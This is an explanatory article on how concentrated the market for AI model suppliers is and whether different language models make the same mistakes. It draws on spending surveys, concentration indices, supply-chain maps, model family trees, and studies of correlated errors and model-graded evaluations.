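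Djourelova also repeated the analysis with reliance on Reuters, which did not adjust its language until 2014 and then did so less abruptly. Reliance on Reuters did not predict the same change in opinion, as it should have if newspapers that buy a lot of wire copy served places where opinion was softening anyway.

Support also fell for letting the police question people they suspect of being in the country illegally and for fining businesses that employ them. The estimated effect on support for granting legal status to some of these immigrants was not distinguishable from zero in any single year. The effect on support for border security was clear in counties with one major newspaper, but in counties with two or more, the estimate was slightly smaller and too imprecise to rule out no effect. Opinions changed mainly among moderates in areas with few immigrants.

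A shift of 0.8 points is small, but it looks large relative to the change in what people read. Djourelova's estimates imply that a standard deviation of exposure reduced the phrase's share in local newspapers by a little under two percentage points. The response may be too large to attribute to newspapers alone. AP also supplies broadcasters, so people in the same counties could have heard the new wording from them, and the calculation would attribute that influence to newspapers.

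Five survey experiments listed in the appendix give a rough idea of how much the label matters by comparing "undocumented" with "illegal". Three found that "undocumented" reduced negative views or support for restrictive policies by 8% to 11%, and two found no effect. One of the five also compared "immigrants" with "illegal immigrants" and found a reduction of 29%. AP's change is closer to this last comparison because its writers mostly left out legal status. Some readers may therefore have responded to the missing information as well as the gentler tone.

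The ban may also have affected people whose own newspapers used little AP copy. Firsin (2026), in *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes*, studied areas whose residents had many Facebook connections to the counties more affected by the ban. Attitudes towards immigrants improved in those areas too, especially among people who used social media for political information. Firsin's further results suggest that the change of opinion probably spread from the connected counties. If so, the ban also affected some of Djourelova's comparison counties, and the 0.8 points understate its full effect on opinion.

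## Do AI applications depend on a few models as outlets depend on wires?

Tully, Redfern and colleagues estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received about 88% of what US companies spent on access to language models in 2025. AI applications therefore depend on a few suppliers, much as Dutch news sites depended on ANP. But Chinese models are far ahead on one large marketplace when models are ranked by how much text they process. A model also differs from a wire service in ways that change how an error spreads.

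### Why companies buy instead of building

Both arrangements exist because buying is much cheaper than making. A regional newspaper can't afford reporters in forty capitals, so it subscribes to an agency. A few large companies have built their own AI models, including Bloomberg for finance and Walmart for retail, but most companies now buy finished products. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications in 2025, up from 53% in 2024, and built the rest.

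Model developers charge by the token, a word or part of a word in the model's input or output. Businesses paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 English words) in September 2026, down from $1.15 in March, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

Buyers in both markets often don't name the supplier. *De Telegraaf* never credited ANP, and an application normally carries only its maker's brand. Buyers also tend to use the supplied product unchanged. In late 2025, companies mostly adapted models by giving them instructions or reference documents, and Tully and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a niche technique.

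### How a model differs from a wire

A wire service sends every subscriber the same text, whereas a model writes a new answer to each request, based partly on instructions from the application's maker. If AP misspells a minister's name, anyone can find many of the outlets that printed the error by searching for the misspelling. If a model has a visa rule wrong, a travel app and a law firm's assistant that repeat the mistake will word it differently, and either may avoid it if its maker supplied the official text. A model's errors are therefore harder to find than a wire service's, but an application has more chances to avoid them than a news outlet does.

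A newspaper can have an editor read agency copy before it runs, although the false UCLA football result showed that many websites don't. Many AI applications have no such check. A chat assistant's reply goes straight to the customer, and an agent, which plans and carries out actions itself, may send an email before anyone looks. In Tully and colleagues' survey of November 2025, only 16% of the AI systems in use at established companies and 27% of those at startups were true agents. Most of the others followed fixed steps around a single request to a model. The output of fixed steps can also go unread, so these percentages don't show how much of the output people check.

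An error in wire copy normally concerns one story, as when AP falsely reported an arrest in Boston one afternoon. A fault in a model can recur whenever a request triggers it, until the developer repairs the model or the application's maker replaces it. Suppose a fault spoils one answer in 100,000. Most tests would miss it, but if applications send the model 50 million requests a day, they will give 500 wrong answers daily, spread across different products and people.

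AP announces its corrections, but its subscribers often fail to apply them. When a model runs on its developer's own computers, a fix automatically reaches every application at once. But the developer can change the model without telling anyone, and a change that makes the model worse spreads just as fast. The developer can also withdraw the model.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are more like wire stories in this respect. A company that runs its own copy knows the model will stay the same but has to install any fixes itself.

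### Who receives the money

Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Meta, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller developers shared the other 12%. The researchers inferred spending from a survey that asked 495 decision-makers at US companies how much of their AI work each model handled. They gave larger users more weight and checked the results against published financial figures.

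Economists summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every seller's share in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal sellers score 100. The three largest developers contribute:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The other 12% adds 48 to the index if three companies share it equally and 144 if one company has it all, so the total is about 2,800. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

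Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two dollars picked at random went to the same developer, here 28%. If ten companies each built an application on one developer's models, choosing independently with probabilities equal to these shares, an average of four would use Anthropic. The chance that all ten did would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. At these shares, a fault at one developer could easily affect several applications but would rarely affect all ten. This reasoning fails if different developers' models make the same mistakes. It may also overstate the damage, because each developer sells several models and a fault in one may be absent from the others.

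Some uses are more concentrated than the market as a whole. In programming, the largest use, Anthropic had an estimated 54% of the market and OpenAI 21%. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,357.

Companies do change suppliers. OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Much of the business OpenAI lost evidently went to other large developers. The market was already concentrated in 2023, when the three developers' shares alone produced a concentration index of about 2,700.

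Another investor's survey found a different leader. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, estimated that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Each investor found that a company it partly owned was in the lead, which is a reason for caution about both surveys. The samples also differed. Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 executives, not chosen at random, at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and left out the coding startups that buy heavily from Anthropic. The disagreement hardly affects the question of concentration, since a 56% share alone gives an index above 3,100.

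Wang and colleagues also found that 81% of these companies were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Using several families spreads a company's risk across its tasks, but it doesn't necessarily give any task a backup. A bank that uses Claude for programming and GPT for customer support still loses customer support when GPT fails, unless it has prepared a substitute.

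### How many companies pay each developer

Ramp handles card payments and invoices for businesses, so it can see which AI developers they pay. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. Anthropic first overtook OpenAI on this measure in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*.

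These percentages overlap because a business can pay several developers. Of the businesses, 56.8% paid for any AI. Since 44.8 and 40.6 add up to 85.4, at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. That is at least half of the businesses that paid for AI, so fewer than half relied on only one of the two.

The count gives the same weight to a business that spends $50 a month as to one that spends $5 million. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median business in that group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median business overall. Spending shares therefore mostly reflect a few heavy users. The share of businesses that pay a developer is a better guide to how many separate organisations its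 faults could affect.

Even that share is probably too low, because a business that gets AI as part of Microsoft's office software pays Microsoft, and Ramp would have no payment to the model's developer to count. The Decoder also notes that Ramp's customers are mostly American.

### Why Chinese models lead on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a gateway through which an application can send requests to any of hundreds of models. In the week ending 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and processed 19 trillion, or 9%. A single DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, accounted for 31% of all traffic.

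The change took about a year. In the same week of 2025, OpenRouter handled only 7.18 trillion tokens, and one of its top nine models was Chinese. Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that by July 2026 the top five were all Chinese and open-weight. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz puts open-weight models at 69.1% of the OpenRouter traffic that can be classed as open or closed.

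The surveys and payment records look very different. Tully and colleagues estimated that open-weight models handled 11% of companies' usage in late 2025, and Chinese open-weight models 1%. Ramp found that 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used open models in August 2026. Ramp considers this an overestimate because it counted every business that paid a routing service such as OpenRouter, and those services also sell access to closed models. But Ramp would miss companies that run downloaded models on their own machines without paying a routing service.

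Price explains much of the gap between tokens and spending. If customers spend $10 million on a model that costs $10 per million tokens and the same amount on one that costs $0.20, they get 1 trillion tokens from the first and 50 trillion from the second. The two models have equal shares of spending, but the cheaper one has 98% of the tokens. Two of the top ten entries in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early September 2026 were free versions of models, which add tokens but no spending. OpenRouter warns that models differ in how much they write and how they divide text into tokens, so more tokens need not mean more requests or users.

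OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare prices and change models. Tunguz points out that they can pick the best option for each request, and they often switch. Tencent's Hy4 preview ranked first in early September, but by late November DeepSeek models had held the top two places for five weeks. The rankings leave out models that companies run themselves and requests sent directly to a developer or through a cloud company, so a bank with a long contract for one developer's model would not appear.

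The table gives the index for each set of figures where the published shares allow it.

| What the figures count | Source | Period | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies' spending | Tully and colleagues | 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | about 2,800 |
| Large companies' spending | Wang and colleagues | survey published January 2026 | OpenAI 56% | at least 3,100 |
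| Businesses paying each developer | Kharazian | October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% | none, since shares overlap |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Yicai Global | week to 22 November 2026 | DeepSeek 38% from two models | at least 1,500 |

Companies' spending shows which developers they pay for their most expensive work. Token counts better reflect how much text a fault could appear in, so by that measure a fault in one cheap DeepSeek model could matter more than the model's revenue suggests. Neither measure shows how many people act on the answers.

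### A map of 9,700 organisations

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) traced who supplies whom, which market shares don't show. They started with 36 model developers and searched Google for reports of their deals and partnerships in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract each relationship between two organisations from more than 13,000 documents. The map contains about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that seldom appear.

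Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links. Some of these are supply links, in which one organisation supplies another. Google has 426 of them, Microsoft 331 and OpenAI 311. Cen and colleagues also counted the organisations within two steps downstream, such as the customers of a developer's customers, and found 852 for OpenAI. Amazon has fewer than half as many supply links as Google but reaches almost as many organisations within two steps, 1,018 to Google's 1,019, probably because it rents computers to companies that have many customers of their own.

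Model developers also depend on suppliers. The chip manufacturer TSMC ranks first on a score of how far upstream each supplier stands, and several companies that rent out computing power rank close behind. An outage at one data centre can therefore stop two applications built on competing models at the same time, if the developers of both models rent computing power there.

Cen and colleagues looked for chokepoints, where one failure could affect much of the network, by grouping organisations that share many of the same partners. The groups overlap heavily, and about 55% of links run from one group to another. Cen and colleagues then counted each organisation's partners outside its own group. Among links that concern models, OpenAI has 213 such partners, Google 177, Anthropic 168 and Meta 104. Cen and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of organisations like these.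 The counts are limited evidence for this because they don't show whether a partner could switch to another organisation. For example, a company that announced a small trial with OpenAI is counted the same as one that would have to close without it.

The map's own concentration index for models is only about 360 on the 10,000-point scale. This is compatible with the figure of 2,800 for spending because the map's index includes customers as well as suppliers and counts reported relationships instead of money. Cen and colleagues expect it would be higher if it used revenue.

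They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures are mixed. The share of relationships held by the most connected tenth of companies has trended upwards since 2022, which supports their conclusion. But the concentration index has fallen, as shown by a rise in the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same value. Both can happen when many small companies join the network while the large ones keep adding partners.

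Cen and colleagues built the map from public documents, almost all in English, found through searches with the location set to San Francisco, so private contracts and much of the Chinese market are missing. About 80% of the relationships in a given month appear in only one document. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were fully correct, one had a wrong detail, and the sources for the other four could not be checked. A bigger limitation is that all 15 of the most connected organisations are among the 36 that the search began with, so some of their prominence must come from being starting points. The map is good evidence that these organisations have very many partners, but others outside the starting list could be equally important.

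### Dependence that buyers can't see

A company may depend on a model without knowing it, for example when a supplier resells access to the model. The map by Cen and colleagues includes a news report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. Another report describes IBM renting OpenAI's models when its clients' applications needed a larger model. Such a client might have a contract only with IBM and still lose service when OpenAI has an outage.

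Application makers can also present a model as their own when it is based on another company's. Cursor, a popular programming tool, based an in-house model on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to news reports that Tully and colleagues cite. According to one headline, Cursor and its competitor Windsurf were "found using Chinese AI". Airbnb also relies heavily on Qwen for customer-facing features. A programmer who asked a second Qwen-based tool to check the work of Cursor's model might think the two were unrelated.

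The largest body of evidence on shared ancestry comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models there and built family trees by linking each adapted model to the one it came from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of these, 18 were direct descendants, five of them fine-tuned versions and the rest compressed copies that need less memory. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own.

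Some information about a model's origins is lost as developers adapt one model from another. A model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of adapted models have documentation containing a phrase that marks it as automatically generated. In about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence, usually a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on an adapted version to include a copy of the agreement. But when a descendant of a Gemma model has a different licence from its parent, the new licence is most often a general-purpose one with no such requirement, which removes a clue to where the model came from.

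Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions using weighted word lists, which researchers also use to match newspaper articles to agency copy. By this measure, models from one family were much more alike than models picked at random. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, the two models would differ more from each other than from the parent, because their separate differences would add up. Developers therefore seem to change their models in similar ways, for instance by listing English as the only language.

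These comparisons cover what developers write about their models, not how the models behave, so they can't show whether descendants repeat their parent's mistakes. The trees will also show a model as unrelated to its real family if its developer doesn't name the parent.

Researchers are working on ways to reconstruct unrecorded family trees of models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses trees in which each model results from fine-tuning its parent on a single task. It assumes that the researcher has every model in the tree. That is realistic for some families on Hugging Face, but not for a commercial application whose maker keeps the intermediate versions private. Distillation makes ancestry even harder to trace, because a developer can train a new model on an older one's outputs without starting from the older model's parameters.

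## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from rival developers give the same wrong answer far more often than they would by guessing at random. Much of this overlap probably comes from questions that are hard for every model. Researchers disagree about how much remains after accounting for question difficulty.

Using models from several developers reduces joint failure only if those models have different faults. Records of which models were built from which are too incomplete to show whether they do, so researchers compare the models' answers instead.

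### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two public leaderboards, each of which tests many models on the same multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face data covers 349 open-weight models and 12,032 questions. The data from Stanford's HELM leaderboard covers 71 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 14,042 questions.

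Two accurate models agree whenever both are right, so counting all agreement would mostly measure accuracy. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so two models choosing among them at random would match 33% of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so the chance rate there is lower, at 13%, but the average pair matched 42% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

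A regression then estimated which features of a pair go with more agreement. The table gives the estimated change in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture (network design) | +7.6 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On HELM, two accurate models from rival companies would therefore probably share more of their wrong answers than two average models from one company. Kim and colleagues conclude that models make more similar errors as they improve. They also found correlated errors in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

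Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 stood out for how often they made the same mistakes. Both were wrong on about 3,100 of HELM's questions (22%), and they gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of these (99.87% agreement). Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which seems to be an extension of the other, agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. Either an undisclosed common origin or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records would explain the match.

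When two models on Hugging Face were both wrong, they still gave different answers 58% of the time. Researchers call it "model multiplicity" when many models do a task about equally well but treat individual cases differently. Gorecki and Hardt note in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) that multiplicity and a strict monoculture can't both exist, and they test the two claims against each other.

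The comparison with chance unrealistically assumes that a mistaken model is equally likely to pick any wrong option. Test writers try to make wrong options tempting, and some tempt more than others. Suppose the three wrong options on a question attract 70%, 20% and 10% of the wrong answers. Two unrelated models that are both wrong will then pick the same option with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%, which is not far below the 60% on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth and some questions may be harder. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) replaces the assumption of random guessing with an estimate, for each question, of how often other models' wrong answers coincide.

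The multiple-choice format can also create patterns unrelated to knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as might happen if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali moved the options around, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question, and it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali corrected for guessing, a marginal excess remained, which seemed to come from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

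### A measure that allows for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose one model is right on 90% of two-option questions and another on 80%. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 72% of the questions and both wrong on 2%, so their expected agreement is 74%. If they actually agree on 87%, their similarity is (0.87 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and 1 means they always agree.

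When there are more than two options, Goel and colleagues divide the "both wrong" part of the expected agreement by the number of wrong options, which treats the wrong options as equally likely. The full version of their measure uses the probability that a model gives to every option, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts as different from one that is 99% sure.

They applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted into five groups by accuracy. For each model, they averaged its similarity to other developers' models in the same group. This average rose with accuracy, including in all 14 subjects of one of their two tests.

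The rise was steeper among models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before this training, a Falcon model's similarity to Llama and Mistral models of comparable accuracy was 0.04 and 0.02, respectively. For the instruction-tuned versions, it was 0.17 and 0.16. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. If so, their models share a source of error even though none is built on another.

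### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. Suppose the judge would get 80% of the questions right and the model under test gets 60% right. If the tested model repeats all of the judge's wrong answers, the judge will accept that 20% as well as the 60% that are right, and will give the model a score of 80%.

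Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the correct answer as wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether written answers from 39 models were right, without showing them the correct answers. A judge's scores were strongly correlated with its similarity to the models it marked (0.84 on average). The correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after they adjusted for accuracy, so it can't be explained only by similar models being better. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice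 version (51% to 41%).

More recent judges make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares models used as judges to choose the better of two answers. Among leading models from different companies, errors had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. Six leading judges had an average correlation of 0.44, which makes them equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges by the effective-number formula. Kohli found a similar figure of 2.2 for a panel of nine. The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one was 0.07. We would expect a higher figure if the same questions were hard for every model, though weaker judges' many scattered errors would also lower it. The experiment does not show why errors are more correlated among leading judges than between leading and open-weight ones.

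In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items in three sets of language questions. If judges with the same error rates made mistakes independently, the expected number would be far below one in each set. The paper notes that differences in item difficulty could also produce this result, and some of the human labels may be debatable.

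### How two unrelated models can look alike

A simple example shows how much question difficulty can increase the overlap between models' mistakes. Suppose a test consists of two-option questions, of which 80% are easy and every model gets them right. The other 20% are hard, and each model gets half of them right, independently of the others.

Each model is right on 80% + 10% = 90% of the test. Two models agree on all the easy questions and on half of the hard ones, which is also 90%. From accuracy alone, the expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Their similarity is therefore:

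(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The two models look similar even though they share nothing. They are also both wrong on the same 5% of the test, five times the 1% their accuracy would imply if their errors were independent.

The same arithmetic can make similarity rise with capability. If each model instead gets a random 70% of the easy questions right, and does as well as before on the hard ones, accuracy falls to 66%, observed agreement to 56.4% and expected agreement to 55.1%, which gives a similarity of 0.03. The similarity between two unrelated models could therefore rise from 0.03 to 0.44 just because both mastered the easy questions, since all their remaining mistakes would be on the hard ones.

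To check this possibility, Goel and colleagues grouped the questions by how many models had answered them correctly. The average similarity was about the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not an important cause of the trend. Their description doesn't make clear whether they recalculated the expected agreement within each group. If they did, the result is evidence of something besides difficulty, because in the example the similarity within the hard questions is zero. Tempting wrong answers could still explain part of the similarity.

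### Separating difficulty from similarity

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that both leaderboard studies chose too simple a null model, the assumption about how often independent systems would agree. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. The null model that Jo and colleagues use instead comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

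probability that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θ is the model's ability, and d is higher for easier questions. The factor a, called discrimination, sets how much ability matters on that question. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, 1 becoming 84% and −1 becoming 16%. If θ and a are both 1, the model has a 98% chance of answering correctly on an easy question with d = 1 and a 16% chance on a hard one with d = −2.

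Jo and colleagues then subtract the predicted probability from the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This difference, the residual, is +0.84 when a model correctly answers a question it had a 16% chance of getting right. If two models tend to do better or worse than predicted on the same questions, their residuals are correlated, and the models agree more than ability and difficulty can explain. In the example with easy and hard questions, the residuals are uncorrelated, so the apparent similarity of 0.44 disappears.

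In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues applied this method to the same two leaderboards, with 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the estimates also account for how tempting each wrong option is. They compared the earlier studies' measures with two versions of item response theory, one that treats all items as equally difficult and one that gives each item its own difficulty. Accounting for differences in difficulty made the correlations much smaller, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

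### How similar models hide their similarity

Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real similarity. If ten applications all pass on one model's answers, then on each question either all ten are right or all ten are wrong. Item response theory will treat the questions they get right as very easy and the ones they get wrong as very hard, and will predict every answer almost perfectly. This leaves almost no residuals to correlate, so the ten applications look independent.

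In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues first analysed only OpenAI's models from HELM. The correlations were little more than noise, although these models probably have much in common. Correlations among OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added other companies' models to the analysis.

Jo and colleagues repeated the test with 57 small models they had trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and these differed only in their settings. The forests looked unrelated when analysed alone, but increasingly alike as the researchers added two other types of model and then 25 artificial ones whose answers were right or wrong at random.

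The low correlations on HELM therefore have two possible explanations, and Jo and colleagues can't tell which is correct. The models may be independent once question difficulty is taken into account, or they may all be so similar that their shared weaknesses look like question difficulty in the analysis.

"Difficulty" can mislead here because it covers anything that makes these particular models fail. Suppose a popular website gives the wrong date for a treaty and every developer trains on that page. All the models will miss a question about the date, so it will count as hard under item response theory, even though anyone could answer it by reading the treaty. Adjusting for difficulty can therefore hide the errors that make people worry about shared training data.

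### Any agreement can be explained away

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can account for any amount of agreement. Their proof gives each question a hidden type, which is the full list of which models get it right. For ten models there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, types. Once the type is known, every model's result is certain, so learning one model's result doesn't help predict another's. The results are therefore formally independent given the type, even if all ten models are copies of the same one.

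Nobody would seriously propose this null model, but more realistic ones also leave less correlation unexplained as they become more flexible. When Jo and colleagues included several kinds of ability in their null models instead of one, the leftover correlations shrank towards zero on both leaderboards. The data can't determine how flexible a null model should be, yet that choice can change the result from similarity everywhere, if the model is too simple, to none at all, if it is too flexible.

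They therefore advise researchers to use theory to decide in advance what the null model may explain. Someone studying whether shared training causes joint failures shouldn't use a null model that already accounts for the effects of shared training. Researchers should also use a varied set of models and questions, repeat the analysis with several reasonable null models, and look for an interpretable reason when the results differ.

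Jo and colleagues followed this advice themselves and allowed for two kinds of ability. On HELM, the models still fell along a single line from less to more accurate, which left the question open. On Hugging Face, they formed two clusters, mostly by developer and model family rather than by overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists on Hugging Face. This fits the regression by Kim and colleagues, in which models there agreed more when they shared an architecture or a company.

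### A small independent study

In August 2026, the website Future Shock published a similar analysis, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), under the names of Nicholas Zinner and "Beacon Bot". It used existing records of 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median similarity between two models was 0.498 on the measure that Goel and colleagues use. The median correlation was −0.018 after an adjustment for question difficulty with item response theory.

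Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions for a comparison. The adjustment could also have hidden some real similarity, as it did with OpenAI's models. Zinner therefore asked ten models 1,500 new questions, which closed the gaps in the records. After the adjustment, a small correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families (plausible range 0.039 to 0.093).

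Zinner also grouped the models by which questions they failed and checked whether the groups matched the models' developers. The scores were 0.012 for the existing records and −0.071 for the new panel, where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The number of developers a buyer uses would therefore be a poor guide to how independent its models are. But the comparison of existing records covered only six families, and the published files don't include the individual answers, so nobody else can fully check the calculations.

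This modestly supports Jo and colleagues. It suggests that, on other data too, difficulty explains most of the kind of similarity they found in their first experiment, and that a little remains when the questions are new. In contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that the scores of eight leading models across 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, which fell only to 0.84 after adjusting for difficulty. That result is weaker evidence than the leaderboard analyses because it covers so few tasks and models.

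### Questions that every model gets wrong

All these measures compare models in pairs, but pairwise results don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. The table shows two ways in which models A, B and C could each get two of four questions wrong.

| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
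| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, every model is 50% accurate and every pair of models shares exactly one error. But all three models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Even a perfect method of choosing among their answers would therefore reach only 94.8% accuracy.

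A standard statistical model fitted to the errors shared by pairs of models predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the problems. The observed rate was about 2.5 times that, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 3.4 times. There was no gap between the predicted and observed rates for two models, but one grew as more models were included. The data come from a single snapshot in 2026, so this isn't evidence that failures are becoming more widely shared over time. Chen attributes the gap to a small group of problems that every model gets wrong, which resembles the shared fraction b in the beta-factor model.

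Some of the 17 problems may not be real failures. The best single model scored only 83.6% on a test that leading models had largely solved a year earlier. A computer program marked the answers by matching them to a key, so an error in the key, or a correct answer in an unexpected form, could cause every model to be marked wrong. Chen acknowledges that the marking is sensitive to how the program extracts answers, and had already re-marked all the results after an earlier version misjudged wordy answers. However, all 18 models in a programming test also failed the same 5 of 63 problems, and that test checked answers by running the code.

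The form of the question also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, every model got the same 10 questions (12.7%) wrong, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. A panel of five models marked the written answers, so the judges' shared errors may have affected the count.

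Guessing explains much of this difference. If 50 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is 0.75⁵⁰, or less than one in a million. The leaderboards use multiple-choice questions, so they can make failure by every model look rarer than it would be in chat assistants or coding tools, where users seldom supply a list of possible answers.

### Would a different model have been right?

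If a patient asks three chat assistants whether two medicines are safe together and all three wrongly say yes, the patient faces the same danger whether the question was hard or the assistants shared a model. An estimate of harm should therefore count every joint failure, without adjusting for the difficulty of the question. The cause does matter for preventing further failures. An unrelated model may give the right answer if the three assistants share a fault, but if the question is hard for every model, a fourth assistant will probably be wrong too and the patient needs a pharmacist.

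Estimates of quantities give another clue about why models make the same mistakes, because an estimate can be too high or too low. If a hard question only left models unsure, unrelated models should guess too high about as often as too low. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 estimation questions. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Even after correcting for that tendency, they found a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 between two models' average errors on the same questions, so the models mostly erred in the same direction.

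Similar training text, questions that mislead everyone, or mistakes in the answer key could produce that result, but uncertainty alone could not. An audit found possible mistakes in the key for 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions made little difference. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, which suggests that the cause was common to all 15 models.

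Researchers can measure how much sharing a model adds to the correlation between errors by comparing repeated answers from one model with answers from different models. The table gives this correlation and, in brackets, how many independent applications ten would be equivalent to.

| Study | One model, asked repeatedly | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, estimates | 0.91 (1.1) | 0.59 (1.6) |
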